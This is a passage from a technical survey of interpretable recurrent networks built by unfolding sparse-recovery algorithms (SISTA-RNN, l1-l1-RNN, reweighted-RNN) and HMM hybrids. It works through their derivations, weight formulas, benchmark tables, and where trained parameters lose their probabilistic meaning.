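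Tests on artificial data show when the hybrid design helps. Krakovna generated sequences from a known five-state process, with a yes-or-no outcome that depended on the hidden state, on the visible observations or on both. When the outcome depended on the state alone, the HMM scored −0.47, the LSTM −0.51 and the sequential hybrid −0.48. When it depended on the observations alone, the HMM scored −0.59, while the LSTM and the hybrid both scored −0.53. When it depended on both, the HMM and the LSTM scored −0.56 and the hybrid −0.53. Krakovna had looked for settings in which the HMM and the LSTM would differ, so these results come from favourable conditions. Still, it makes sense that a readable component helps most when the data really contain a few discrete states.

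In medical monitoring, the application that motivated the work, the HMM did almost as well alone as with an LSTM when given continuous signals. The score of −0.68 for predicting one patient's heartbeats came from signals that Krakovna and Doshi-Velez had reduced to yes-or-no values. The November version of their paper also used the original continuous signals, and the same kind of HMM with ten states then scored −0.34, compared with −0.33 for the best hybrids and the best LSTM. When they trained on 15 patients and tested on 5 others, the HMM, the LSTM and the hybrid all scored −0.54 on continuous signals. The choice of input made far more difference than the choice of model. If these results hold up on more patients, a clinician who wants to read the model could do without the LSTM.

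Wu, Hughes and colleagues later studied a version of the hybrid with a GRU in place of the LSTM. More recent work joins HMMs to large language models, mainly because an HMM can calculate exact probabilities for text not yet written, such as the probability that a required word will still appear. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) uses a linear map to turn a transformer's last hidden vector into the belief over the HMM's states, from which the HMM works out the possible continuations. When the task was to write sentences under given constraints, the outputs always met the constraints, as with an ordinary HMM, and their BLEU-4 score, which measures overlap with reference sentences, rose from 0.290 to 0.321. A reader can follow the HMM's tables from the belief onwards, but the belief comes from the transformer.

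## A recurrent network derived from a sparse probabilistic model

Garner and Tong's weights lost the meanings given by their derivation during training. Wisdom and colleagues tried to preserve such meanings in their recurrent network, the SISTA-RNN. They started with a probabilistic model of signals that change gradually and an iterative algorithm that searches for the most probable hidden vector under that model, then turned the algorithm's iterations into the network's layers. Training adjusts the model's parameters, and fixed formulas convert them into weights. Wisdom and colleagues published several of the trained values, so readers can check these against the description "perfectly interpretable".

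### Sparse recovery

The underlying problem is to reconstruct a signal from fewer measurements than it has values. Suppose two unknown numbers satisfy 2h₁ + h₂ = 2. Infinitely many pairs fit, including (1, 0), (0.5, 1) and (0, 2). Of these, (1, 0) has the smallest sum of absolute values, and only one of its entries is non-zero. If most of the unknowns are likely to be zero, (1, 0) is the natural choice.

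In general, a signal y has N values, such as the brightness of N pixels, and a measurement matrix A with fewer than N rows turns it into a shorter vector x = A y + noise. One then assumes that a few patterns are enough to build the signal. A dictionary D holds the patterns in its columns, so that y = D h, and most entries of the coefficient vector h are zero. Sparse recovery looks for the h that minimises

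½ ‖x − A D h‖² + λ ‖h‖₁

where ‖·‖² adds up the squares of a vector's entries and ‖h‖₁ adds up the absolute values. The solution is the most probable h under Gaussian noise and a Laplace prior. The number λ sets how much a worse fit is worth accepting for smaller and fewer coefficients.

### The iterative soft-thresholding algorithm

The absolute value has a corner at zero, so in general no formula gives the minimum directly. The iterative soft-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) approaches it in steps. Each iteration first improves the fit:

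u = h + (1/α) Dᵀ Aᵀ (x − A D h)

The bracketed term is the part of the measurements that the current h does not account for. The matrix DᵀAᵀ converts this remainder into corrections to the coefficients, and 1/α is the step size.

The iteration then brings in the penalty. For each coefficient separately, it minimises ½(h − u)² + (λ/α)|h|. Where h is positive, the derivative is h − u + λ/α, which is zero at h = u − λ/α. That value is positive only if u exceeds λ/α. The negative side mirrors this, and for any u in between, the minimum lies at exactly zero. The result is soft-thresholding with threshold b = λ/α:

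soft_b(u) = sign(u) · max(|u| − b, 0)

With a threshold of 0.25, for example, 0.9 becomes 0.65 and 0.15 becomes 0.

If α is at least the largest eigenvalue of DᵀAᵀAD, an iteration never increases the objective, because it minimises a simpler function that equals the objective at the current h and is nowhere below it. Progress can still be slow. *Deep Recurrent NMF for Speech Separation by Unfolding Iterative Thresholding* (2017) gives the rate of convergence as 1/K, where K is the number of iterations, so doubling K only halves the guaranteed bound on the remaining gap.

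Collecting the terms in h gives

h ← soft( S h + V x ),  with S = I − (1/α) DᵀAᵀAD and V = (1/α) DᵀAᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. This has the form of the plain recurrent update, with soft-thresholding as the activation function and the same input at every iteration. The entries of S off the diagonal also have a clear role. If two patterns produce similar measurements, the entry that links them is negative, so a large coefficient for one pattern lowers the other at the next iteration. The two patterns compete to explain the same data.

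### LISTA and deep unfolding

Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, wanted sparse codes for real-time pattern recognition, for which algorithms like ISTA are often too slow. Their learned ISTA, or LISTA, keeps the form of the update but runs a small, fixed number of iterations, with S, V and the thresholds trained to bring the output close to the exact solution. They treated a second algorithm, which updates one coefficient at a time, in the same way. The trained version needed a tenth of the computation to reach the same error.

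Hershey, Le Roux and Weninger later generalised the idea and named it deep unfolding. Each iteration of an algorithm becomes a layer of a network, and the algorithm's parameters are trained by gradient descent. *Loss Function Design for Deep Unfolded Sparse Signal Recovery* (2025) explains that this works as long as each step is differentiable with respect to the parameters. *Theoretical Perspectives on Deep Learning Methods in Inverse Problems* (2022) adds that unfolded networks often have considerably fewer parameters than standard ones and did well in fastMRI, a competition in reconstructing medical scans.

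Unfolding alone doesn't make weights readable. Before training, LISTA's S and V can both come from the same dictionary, but gradient descent changes each independently, and afterwards there may be no dictionary that yields both. Wisdom and colleagues instead trained A, D, α and the other parameters of the algorithm and recalculated the weights from them.

### The model for a sequence

They also extended sparse recovery to signals that change over time. At every step t the model has a signal y_t = D h_t and assumes

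```
x_t = A D h_t + Gaussian noise of variance σ²

p(h_t | h_(t−1)) ∝ exp( −ν₁ ‖h_t‖₁ − (ν₂/2) ‖D h_t − F D h_(t−1)‖² )
```

Here σ² is unrelated to the activation function σ, and ∝ means "equal up to a factor that does not depend on h_t". ν₁ sets how strongly the model favours sparse coefficients. The matrix F predicts each signal from the one before it, and ν₂ is the precision of this prediction (the reciprocal of its error variance). A high ν₂ ties successive signals closely together.

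To find the most probable coefficients for a whole sequence, take the negative logarithm of these probabilities, add it up over all steps and multiply by σ². Apart from terms that Wisdom and colleagues treat as constant, this gives the objective

Σ_t ( ½ ‖x_t − A D h_t‖² + λ₁ ‖h_t‖₁ + (λ₂/2) ‖D h_t − F D h_(t−1)‖² )

with λ₁ = σ²ν₁ and λ₂ = σ²ν₂. Wisdom and colleagues print 2σ²ν₁ and 2σ²ν₂, which is twice as much. Their values would be right if the objective had the full squared error in place of half of it. The slip does not affect the network, because training adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ directly, but anyone who uses the printed formula to get from a trained λ₁ back to ν₁ will find half the correct value.

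### From the algorithm to the weights

Minimising the objective over a whole sequence requires waiting until the sequence ends. Wisdom, Powers and colleagues (2017) wanted an estimate as soon as each input arrived, so in *Building Recurrent Networks by Unfolding Iterative Thresholding for Sequential Sparse Recovery* they fix the previous estimate, ĥ_(t−1), and minimise only the terms for step t.

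The prediction from the previous step then acts like a set of additional measurements. Put √λ₂ · D underneath the matrix A D and √λ₂ · F D ĥ_(t−1) underneath the input x_t. The squared difference between the longer vectors contains both the measurement error and the prediction error, and what remains is an ordinary sparse recovery problem that ISTA can solve. This gives sequential ISTA, or SISTA:

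```
p = Dᵀ F D ĥ_(t−1)
h = p

repeat K times:
    z = h − (1/α) Dᵀ (AᵀA + λ₂ I) D h + (1/α) DᵀAᵀ x_t + (λ₂/α) p
    h = soft(z) with threshold λ₁/α

ĥ_t = h
output: D ĥ_t
```

The vector p is the prediction expressed as coefficients. (Multiplying by Dᵀ undoes multiplication by D if the columns of D have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, as in the experiment described below.) The iterations start from p, which also influences the estimate in each iteration through the term (λ₂/α) p.

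Each iteration becomes one layer of the network. Write P for DᵀFD. The weights are then

| Weight | Formula | What it multiplies |
|---|---|---|
| V, in every layer | (1/α) DᵀAᵀ | the input x_t |
| S, from layer 2 on | I − (1/α) Dᵀ(AᵀA + λ₂I)D | the result of the layer below |
| W, in layer 1 | S P + (λ₂/α) P | the previous estimate |
| W, from layer 2 on | (λ₂/α) P | the previous estimate |
| U | D | the final estimate, to give the output |

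All thresholds equal λ₁/α. Every layer in this network receives the input and also the previous state of the top layer, because that state is the finished estimate. In an ordinary stack of recurrent layers, only the lowest layer receives the input, and each layer receives its own previous state.

Suppose the network has a single coefficient, with A = D = F = 1, α = 2, λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 1. The formulas then give V = 0.5, S = 0, W = 0.5 in every layer and a threshold of 0.25. The network averages the previous estimate with the new input and moves the result 0.25 towards zero, stopping at zero. The two have equal weight because λ₂ = 1 assumes that the prediction is as reliable as the measurement. If the previous estimate is 0.8 and the input is 1, the average is 0.9 and the new estimate is 0.65. If the previous estimate is 0.2 and the input is 0.1, the average of 0.15 is below the threshold,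 so the new estimate is 0.

Choosing α = 2 makes S equal to 0, so a single iteration reaches the exact minimum here and further layers change nothing. With α = 4 and everything else unchanged, S is 0.5, and the first example goes from 0.8 to 0.725, 0.688 and 0.669 in three iterations, each halving the distance to 0.65. With many coefficients, some combinations typically converge much more slowly than others, and no single step size suits them all.

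### Recovering images column by column

Wisdom and colleagues tested the network on images from Caltech-256, a collection of 30,607 photographs. They converted the photographs to greyscale, cropped each one to a central square and reduced it to 128 × 128 pixels. Each column of an image served as one time step, in order from one side to the other. A random matrix A compressed each column of 128 pixels to 32 numbers, and the network had to reconstruct the column from these numbers and its estimate of the previous column.

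The dictionary began as 128 orthogonal wavelets, which are short wave-like patterns of different widths and positions. F began as the identity matrix, so the network initially predicted that each column would look like the one before. The network had three layers. Wisdom and colleagues trained every parameter, including A and the starting vector h₀, on 24,485 images to minimise the squared reconstruction error.

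The SISTA-RNN was compared with a trained LSTM and a trained generic RNN with soft-thresholding, both with three layers and random initial weights. The other baselines were algorithms that learned only a few settings from the original images. These were SISTA with three iterations, which is the SISTA-RNN before training, SISTA run until it converged, and ℓ₁-homotopy, which had the advantage of processing three columns at once and being given the true coefficients at the start.

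The table gives the mean squared error and peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) on 3,061 test images. PSNR is logarithmic, and each 10-decibel increase corresponds to a tenfold reduction in squared error.

| Method | Iterations or layers | Trained | Squared error | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SISTA | 3 | no | 4,740 | 12.1 |
| SISTA, converged | up to 1,825 | no | 3,530 | 13.4 |
| ℓ₁-homotopy | up to 314 | no | 1,490 | 17.1 |
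| LSTM | 3 | yes | 727 | 20.7 |
| Generic RNN | 3 | yes | 720 | 20.7 |
| SISTA-RNN | 3 | yes | 584 | 21.7 |

The scores seem to use a brightness scale from 0 to 255. On that scale, the SISTA-RNN's typical error is about 24 grey levels, compared with 27 for the other two trained networks and 69 for SISTA before training. Most of the improvement comes from training and appears in all three trained networks. The SISTA-RNN's probabilistic structure lowers the squared error by a further 19% relative to the generic RNN, and the SISTA-RNN also trains much faster.

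Some of this advantage comes from the initial weights. In their 2017 paper, Wisdom and colleagues trained a version with separate weights in each layer, and its squared error was 637 with random initial weights and 541 with initial weights calculated from SISTA. The generic RNN's error was 720, so the way the layers are connected explains a little under half of the improvement, and the better initial weights explain the rest. It is unclear how much these differences would vary over repeated runs, because there is only one score per method. The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage on this task, since adjacent columns of a photograph are similar and a long memory may not help.

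### The trained parameters

The following table compares some of the network's parameters before and after training. The last two rows follow from the first three.

| Quantity | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| λ₁, weight of the sparsity penalty | 0.5 | 3.07 |
| λ₂, weight of the prediction error | 1 | −0.04 |
| α, reciprocal of the step size | 1 | 2.02 |
| λ₁/α, threshold | 0.5 | 1.52 |
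| λ₂/α, pull of the prediction in each layer | 1 | −0.02 |

Wisdom and colleagues interpret the larger λ₁ as a sign that sparsity had become more important, and the larger α as a smaller step. A larger α is a smaller step by definition, but the interpretation of λ₁ is less certain because λ₁ also has to suit the small number of iterations. Each iteration moves a coefficient towards zero by at most the threshold, so three iterations can apply less shrinkage than a full minimisation would. A network with three layers may need a larger λ₁ for that reason, whatever the images are like.

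D and F barely changed, which Wisdom and colleagues take as a sign that they suited the data. But then it is unclear why the squared error fell from 4,740 to 584. Changing λ₁ and λ₂ is unlikely to have been enough, because the 2017 paper describes a random search over both, from 0.001 to 10, and the best result with three iterations and α = 1 was still 4,740. (That paper gives the best values as 0.02 and 0.002, but the earlier one lists the same error with 0.5 and 1, so it is unclear which settings produced it.) The remaining possible causes are changes to α, h₀ and the measurement matrix A, and many changes to D and F that are too small to notice individually. Wisdom and colleagues do not comment on how A and h₀ changed.

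A matters most for interpretation because it represents the known, fixed matrix that compressed the images. If training changed the network's copy of A, the reconstructed images may have improved, but the copy no longer describes how the measurements were made. Keeping A fixed during training would have avoided this problem and shown how much of the improvement depended on changing A.

The clearest failure is λ₂, which should equal σ²ν₂, the product of a variance and a precision. Neither can be negative, so no probabilistic model of the stated kind has λ₂ = −0.04. The derivation also breaks down, since it uses the square root of λ₂. The objective no longer has a minimum either, so there is no most probable coefficient vector for the algorithm to find. With 32 measurements for 128 pixels, a column can change in many ways without affecting the measurements, and along these directions the negative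 term dominates once the coefficients are large enough. For a single coefficient that does not affect the measurements, with a prediction of 0, the objective is 3.07|h| − 0.02h². As |h| grows, this rises at first, then falls without limit, dropping below zero beyond |h| = 154.

In practice, the negative value does little harm, because the term now pushes the estimate away from the prediction by about 2% of the distance between them at each of only three iterations.

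Wisdom and colleagues acknowledge that λ₂ has lost its meaning and suggest forcing it to stay non-negative, which they write on their conference poster could restore its interpretability. They present this as an example of learning from a trained model how to improve its design. This is a fair point, since the entries in an LSTM's recurrent matrix have no correct sign, so no one could have noticed a wrong one. The constraint would restore the sign of λ₂, but training drove λ₂ from 1 to slightly below zero, so the constrained value might well end up at or near zero. That would mean the previous column is almost no help in predicting the next, which would be a strange conclusion to draw about photographs.

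### Where the network keeps its memory

The formulas for the weights explain how λ₂ can vanish while the network still uses the previous column. From layer 2 on, the previous estimate enters only through (λ₂/α) P, which training reduced to almost nothing. In layer 1 it also enters as the starting point. If the columns of D are at right angles and have length 1, λ₂ cancels out of the first layer's W altogether and leaves

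W = (I − (1/α) DᵀAᵀAD) P

So in the trained network, whose D is still close to the original wavelets, the previous column matters almost only as the starting point for the iterations. In directions that the 32 measurements do not cover, this matrix passes the prediction on without shrinking it, and only the thresholding reduces it.

The starting point has a lasting effect only if the algorithm stops before it converges. The single-coefficient example shows this with A = D = F = 1, λ₁ = 0.5 and α = 4, but with λ₂ now set to 0. The input is 1. After three iterations, a run that starts from 0.8 reaches 0.63, and one that starts from 0.2 reaches 0.37. If the iterations continue, both runs converge to 0.5 and the previous estimate no longer has any effect. With λ₂ = 0, the objective doesn't link one time step to the next, so its exact solution has no memory, and the network has memory only because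 it stops after three iterations.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to read the parameters as a description of the data. When λ₂ is close to zero, successive columns are unrelated in the model, but a reader may wrongly conclude that the network also treats them as unrelated. The number of layers, which is not a parameter of the probabilistic model, now determines how much the network retains.

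Three iterations of SISTA can end far from a solution. Running it to convergence took up to 1,825 iterations and lowered the squared error from 4,740, the untrained network's score, to 3,530. The 2017 paper also tests an algorithm that adapts its step size. It converged in at most 420 iterations and reached 3,520, so the remaining error seems to come from the model with its hand-set parameters. The trained network does far better than either algorithm without coming any closer to solving the model's optimization problem, because it was trained to produce accurate images, whether or not they solve that problem. *Learning step sizes for unfolded sparse coding* shows that a large class of unfolded algorithms can converge to the solution of the sparse recovery problem only if their last layers correspond to ISTA, but a three-layer network trained on images does not have to converge in that sense.

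One could test the trained parameters by running the algorithm to convergence and checking whether the images get better or worse. If they got worse, the parameters would be settings for a three-step procedure rather than a good description of photographs. With λ₂ = −0.04, there is no minimum to converge to, so the test would require changing λ₂ first.

### How closely the objective follows the model

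Some of the gap between the network and its model exists before training, starting with the fixed previous estimate. An HMM's filter carries a probability for every state, so a later symbol can still favour a state that looked unlikely before, whereas SISTA passes on a single vector with no measure of its uncertainty. It reconstructs each column as if the previous estimate were exact, and later columns never correct earlier ones. Even if every iteration ran to convergence, each step would give the most probable h_t assuming the previous estimate was correct, and the resulting sequence can differ from the most probable sequence as a whole.

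The objective for the whole sequence is also not quite the one the stated model implies, because it leaves out a term at every step. The probabilities of all possible h_t have to add up to 1, so the formula for p(h_t | h_(t−1)) needs a factor 1/Z, which adds ln Z to the negative logarithm. Z depends on h_(t−1). For one coefficient with D = F = 1, ν₁ = 0.5 and ν₂ = 1, Z is 1.75 if the previous coefficient was 0, 1.59 if it was 0.8 and 0.63 if it was 3.

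This omission has a surprisingly large effect. In the example, when a coefficient is already large, increasing it by 1 raises its own sparsity penalty by about 0.5 and lowers ln Z at the following step by about the same amount, so the two changes nearly cancel. Under the model as written, a large coefficient at any step except the last can therefore grow with almost no further penalty, while the objective applies the full penalty. SISTA avoids this problem within each step, because Z is constant once the previous estimate is fixed. But the objective for the whole sequence is then the negative log-likelihood of a somewhat different model.

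The model's parameters are also harder to interpret separately than their names suggest. The sparsity term pulls each prediction towards zero, so in the same example a coefficient of 3 leads on average to 2.5 at the next step rather than 3. F is therefore not exactly the matrix that predicts the next signal, and ν₂ is not exactly the precision of its error. λ₁ is the product of σ² and ν₁, and the network has no separate parameter for either, so its rise from 0.5 to 3.07 could mean noisier measurements or a stronger preference for sparse coefficients.

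In this experiment, the true noise variance σ² is zero, because the 2017 paper describes the inputs as x_t = A y_t with no added noise, and 128 orthogonal wavelets can reproduce any column of 128 pixels exactly. Both λ₁ and λ₂ would then have to be zero as well, with only their ratio carrying information about the images. A λ₁ of 3.07 is therefore a setting that makes three iterations work well, and cannot be an estimate of anything in the data. The tables of Krakovna and Doshi-Velez's jointly trained HMM raised the same difficulty.

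The SISTA-RNN fully meets the first requirement of model-level interpretability as defined here, because every weight follows from a formula in seven named parameters: A, D, F, h₀, α, λ₁ and λ₂. The second requirement is that the parameters keep their meanings after training. The parameter λ₂ clearly does not, and it remains an open question whether A does. The step size α keeps its meaning, but it describes the algorithm, not the data.

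*Deep Recurrent NMF for Speech Separation by Unfolding Iterative Thresholding* adapts the SISTA-RNN to recordings of speech in noise. It drops the prediction penalty and uses the previous estimate only as a starting point. This removes λ₂ and the problem of its sign, but it also means that no parameter in the probabilistic model corresponds to the network's memory.

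## What happens to the meaning of weights when unfolded networks are enlarged

Seven parameters determine all the weights of the SISTA-RNN, yet training gave one of these parameters an impossible value. Later unfolded networks reconstruct signals more accurately, but most have more parameters, and each new one needs its own interpretation. Two networks from the Vrije Universiteit Brussel illustrate this. The first has as many named parameters as the SISTA-RNN, and the second adds a full matrix for every layer.

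### An activation function with two flat regions

SISTA penalises the squared difference between a signal and its prediction, which suits Gaussian errors. Between successive video frames, however, most differences are tiny and a few are large, which fits a Laplace distribution better. Le, Luong and Deligiannis (2019), in *Designing recurrent neural networks by unfolding an l1-l1 minimization algorithm*, therefore penalise the absolute difference, and they compare coefficients instead of signals. At each step their network, the ℓ1-ℓ1-RNN, looks for the h_t that minimises

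½ ‖x_t − A D h_t‖² + λ₁ ‖h_t‖₁ + λ₂ ‖h_t − G ĥ_(t−1)‖₁

The matrix G replaces F. Its entry in row i and column j is the amount that coefficient j in the previous frame adds to the prediction for coefficient i in the current frame.

As in ISTA, each iteration first improves the fit and then deals with the penalties one coefficient at a time. Let u be a coefficient after the first part, v its predicted value, b₁ = λ₁/α and b₂ = λ₂/α. The iteration then minimises ½(h − u)² + b₁|h| + b₂|h − v|. This function has corners at 0 and at v, and each corner holds h in place over a range of u. For positive v the result is

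| Range of u | New coefficient |
|---|---|
| above v + b₁ + b₂ | u − b₁ − b₂ |
| from v + b₁ − b₂ to v + b₁ + b₂ | v |
| from b₁ − b₂ to v + b₁ − b₂ | u − b₁ + b₂ |
| from −b₁ − b₂ to b₁ − b₂ | 0 |
| below −b₁ − b₂ | u + b₁ + b₂ |

With b₁ = 0.25, b₂ = 0.1 and v = 0.8, any u between −0.35 and 0.15 gives 0, and any u between 0.95 and 1.15 gives exactly 0.8. The flat region at zero is 2b₁ wide and the one at the prediction is 2b₂ wide, so the function's shape shows both penalties.

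Write φ for this activation function, which takes v from G ĥ_(t−1). The layers are

```
layer 1:        h = φ( S G ĥ_(t−1) + V x_t )
later layers:   h = φ( S h + V x_t )

with V = (1/α) DᵀAᵀ  and  S = I − V A D
```

and the output is D h. Every weight still has a formula, and A has a firmer meaning than in the SISTA-RNN. Le and colleagues compress the frames with the same matrix A that the network uses, and training adjusts both together, so A always describes how the measurements arose.

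λ₂ is less certain to keep its meaning. If it became negative, as in the SISTA-RNN, some ranges in the table would overlap and the activation function would have two values for the same input. Le and colleagues assume that λ₂ is positive, but they describe no constraint that keeps it positive and report no trained value. They began training with λ₁ = 1, λ₂ = 0.01 and α = 1, which makes the second flat region only 0.02 wide. When λ₂ is this small, the previous frame matters mostly as the starting point for the iterations.

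The ℓ1-ℓ1-RNN was tested on moving MNIST, a collection of 10,000 clips of handwritten digits drifting across the picture. Each clip has 20 frames, reduced to 16 × 16 pixels for the test, and the network's dictionary has 1,024 patterns. With half as many measurements as pixels, the ℓ1-ℓ1-RNN reached a PSNR of 44.65 dB and the SISTA-RNN reached 42.52 dB. With a fifth as many measurements as pixels, the ℓ1-ℓ1-RNN reached 30.76 dB, slightly below the SISTA-RNN (30.91 dB) and a GRU (31.09 dB).

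After training, 55% of the coefficients in the last layer were zero, leaving about 460 non-zero coefficients to describe 256 pixels. This is hard to reconcile with the assumption that a few patterns are enough.

### A matrix and a vector for every layer

Luong, Joukovsky and Deligiannis (2020), in *Interpretable Deep Recurrent Neural Networks via Unfolding Reweighted l1-l1 Minimization*, extended this design to the reweighted-RNN. Its objective is

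½ ‖x_t − A D Z h_t‖² + λ₁ ‖g ∘ Z h_t‖₁ + λ₂ ‖g ∘ (Z h_t − G ĥ_(t−1))‖₁

where ∘ multiplies entry by entry, g is a vector of positive numbers and Z is a square matrix. The vector g is easy to explain: a large entry makes the corresponding coefficient expensive, as if it had a Laplace prior with a sharper peak. Z is harder to explain, because h_t appears in the objective only as part of the product Z h_t. If Z is invertible, one can minimise over the product directly, and Z drops out of the problem for that step. It amounts to a change of coordinates, like storing the sum and difference of two counts instead of the counts.

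In the network, each layer l has its own matrix Z_l and vector g_l:

```
layer 1:        h = Φ_1( Z_1 (S G ĥ_(t−1) + V x_t) )
layer l > 1:    h = Φ_l( Z_l (S h + V x_t) )
```

Each layer improves the fit as before, multiplies the result by Z_l and then applies its activation function. For unit i, b₁ and b₂ are now λ₁/α and λ₂/α times entry i of g_l, so every unit in every layer has its own activation function, which makes 3,072 in a network with three layers of 1,024 units. The network depends on λ₁ and λ₂ only through their products with g_l. Doubling every g_l and halving λ₁ and λ₂ changes nothing, so a trained λ₁ can't be interpreted without g_l.

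Multiplying by Z_l also means that the network no longer minimizes the objective, even if all layers share one Z. Suppose there is a single coefficient, with A = D = 1, α = 2, no penalties and a measurement of 1. The ordinary iteration is h ← 0.5h + 0.5, which converges to the correct value of 1. With Z = 0.5, it becomes h ← 0.25h + 0.25, which converges to 1/3, while the objective has its minimum where Z h = 1, at h = 2. Adding layers would not bring the network to 1 or 2, because the iteration still converges to 1/3.

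When the matrices differ between layers, no single objective of this form describes the whole network. Standard reweighting algorithms also change g between iterations, but they recalculate it from the current estimate so that small coefficients receive larger penalties. In the reweighted-RNN, training fixes each g_l for all inputs, so the penalties do not respond to the estimate.

### Accuracy by compression and depth

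Luong and colleagues used the same moving digits. The tables give PSNR in decibels for the three unfolded networks and for IndRNN, which was the strongest of the generic networks at every compression rate. Each unit in IndRNN feeds back only into itself. The first table covers networks with three layers.

| Measurements as a share of pixels | SISTA-RNN | ℓ1-ℓ1-RNN | Reweighted-RNN | IndRNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
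| 10% | 25.16 | 24.68 | 26.25 | 25.68 |
| 20% | 31.53 | 30.79 | 34.19 | 32.90 |
| 30% | 36.96 | 37.77 | 42.39 | 37.12 |
| 40% | 39.57 | 40.35 | 46.03 | 40.84 |
| 50% | 41.56 | 43.35 | 48.70 | 45.49 |

The second keeps the share at 20% and varies the number of layers.

| Layers | SISTA-RNN | ℓ1-ℓ1-RNN | Reweighted-RNN | IndRNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.41 | 28.49 | 29.19 | 30.12 |
| 2 | 30.67 | 30.19 | 32.12 | 32.73 |
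| 3 | 31.53 | 30.79 | 34.19 | 32.90 |
| 4 | 32.56 | 31.80 | 35.99 | 20.65 |
| 5 | 33.07 | 32.50 | 36.91 | 25.17 |
| 6 | 31.99 | 32.00 | 38.90 | 20.90 |

At 30%, the reweighted-RNN beats the ℓ1-ℓ1-RNN by 4.6 dB, which means its squared error is roughly a third as large. Its lead grows with depth, from 0.7 dB with one layer to 6.9 dB with six. Several generic networks failed to train with four or more layers, while all the unfolded ones still worked. There is only one score per setting, but differences this large are unlikely to be chance. The derivation therefore gives the network a useful structure, whether or not its weights mean anything.

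Luong and colleagues credit the gains to over-parameterisation, which means having far more parameters than training examples. With three layers of 1,024 units, the reweighted-RNN has 4.47 million parameters, about 70% of them in the three matrices Z_l. The ℓ1-ℓ1-RNN has about 1.3 million.

The number of parameters cannot be the whole explanation, though. With only 256 units per layer, the reweighted-RNN has about 0.34 million parameters and scores 31.46 at 20%. The ℓ1-ℓ1-RNN never exceeds 30.79 at any width tested, even with 4,096 units per layer and almost 18 million parameters. It seems to help that each layer can do something different, which a single fixed statistical model does not allow.

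### The generalisation bound

Luong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much worse the network can do on new data than on its training data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average loss on new data exceeds the training loss by at most

2R + 4η √(2 ln(4/δ)/m)

where m is the number of training examples, η is the largest possible loss, and R measures how well networks of this kind can fit random noise. For a network with d layers, T time steps, n measurements and k units per layer, they show that R is at most

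√( 2(4dT ln 2 + ln n + ln k)/m ) · √( (Σ_l β_l Λ_l)² ((Λ₀^T − 1)/(Λ₀ − 1))² B² + Λ₀^(2T) ‖h₀‖∞² )

B is an upper bound on the size of the inputs, and ‖h₀‖∞ is the largest absolute value in the starting vector. β_l is an upper bound on the sum of absolute values in any row of layer l's input matrix, and α_l is the same bound for the matrix that multiplies the state. (These α_l are unrelated to the step size.) Λ_l is the product of the α's for all layers above l, and Λ₀ is the product for all layers.

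The first factor grows slowly. With 8,000 training clips, 20 frames, 51 measurements and 1,024 units, it is 0.21 for three layers and 0.29 for six. The second factor can be far larger. Over 20 frames, the fraction that contains Λ₀^T equals 20 if Λ₀ is 1, about 57 if Λ₀ is 1.1 and about 6,600 if Λ₀ is 1.5. Luong and colleagues say that their bound grows only with √T, more slowly than earlier bounds, but this holds only if the norms are small enough to limit the second factor. They do not report the norms of their trained networks.

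The proof uses only the limits α_l and β_l, not the formulas that connect the weights to D and A, so the same guarantee covers any weights of the same size with the same activation functions. The bound is therefore not evidence that the sparse model makes the network generalise.

### How tightly D and A constrain the weights

ISTA's weights satisfy S = I − V A D. In the network of Luong and colleagues, layer l has weights S_l = Z_l S and V_l = Z_l V, so S_l = Z_l − V_l A D. This matches ISTA's coupling only if Z_l is the identity matrix. One can still defend the word "interpretable" in the title of their paper, because D and A enter the weights of every layer. Luong and colleagues add that their coupling meets a known condition for convergence.

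The constraint is also weak. S is invertible unless α equals an eigenvalue of DᵀAᵀAD. When S is invertible, setting Z_l = M S⁻¹ gives S_l = M for any square matrix M, so the weights between layers can take any values. The formulas restrict only the weights on the input. In a layer with 1,024 units and 51 measurements, they reduce the number of free values from 1,100,800 to 1,048,576, or by less than 5%.

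If training left each Z_l close to the identity, a reader could treat it as a small correction to ISTA. This would be easy to check, but Luong and colleagues report only reconstruction scores and learning curves. D and A, which together hold about 6% of the parameters, do keep clear roles. Each column of D is the picture that one unit of the last layer adds to the output, and A still compresses the frames.

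Removing the constraints does not always improve performance much. Giving each layer its own weights lowered the SISTA-RNN's squared error by only 7%. *Accelerating Hierarchical Sparse Predictive Coding with Hybrid Amortized Inference* (2026) cites a result that unfolded ISTA can compete with more flexible networks when only its step sizes are learned, provided the solutions are sparse enough. That result probably does not apply to codes with 45% of their entries non-zero.

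### When a dictionary is identifiable

Even if each column of D is a picture, the data may not determine which pictures they are. Suppose all frames consist of two patterns, a and b. If each frame contains only one of them, in varying strength, the frames lie on two lines, which determine a and b up to sign and length. If every frame contains both in independently varying amounts, the frames can fill the whole plane, and a + b and a − b may describe them just as well. If a and b always occur in equal amounts, the frames determine only their sum.

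A dictionary can be identified at best up to the order, sign and length of its columns. If each code has at most k non-zero entries, every code is unique only if any 2k columns of D are linearly independent. Otherwise, two different codes could produce the same signal. The data must also contain enough examples of enough combinations of patterns. With 256 pixels, any 257 columns are dependent, so k can be at most 128. The ℓ1-ℓ1-RNN used about 460 coefficients, although 256 independent patterns can build any frame. Its codes are therefore not the sparsest available, and this kind of sparsity cannot identify its dictionary.

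*Projecting Assumptions* (2025) argues that an unfolded network learns the underlying patterns, assuming the data are linear combinations of them. Running only a few iterations need not prevent this, because approximate codes are enough to learn a dictionary in theoretical work cited by *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025). But both Brussels networks learn by minimising reconstruction error, which does not reward sparse codes.

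One could train a network several times and compare the dictionaries. Each run would need a different initial dictionary, because both papers start D from the same set of cosine waves, and the results might be similar only for that reason. A related method, the sparse autoencoder, learns a dictionary for the internal vectors of another network. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) cites a paper on this method by Paulo and Belrose with the discouraging title *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*.

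### Transformers derived from sparse coding

*White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023) introduced CRATE, a transformer whose layers imitate an optimisation algorithm. A transformer turns each piece of a text or image into a vector. If H is the matrix of these vectors, CRATE's layers are meant to lower

R_c(H) − R(H) + λ ‖H‖₀

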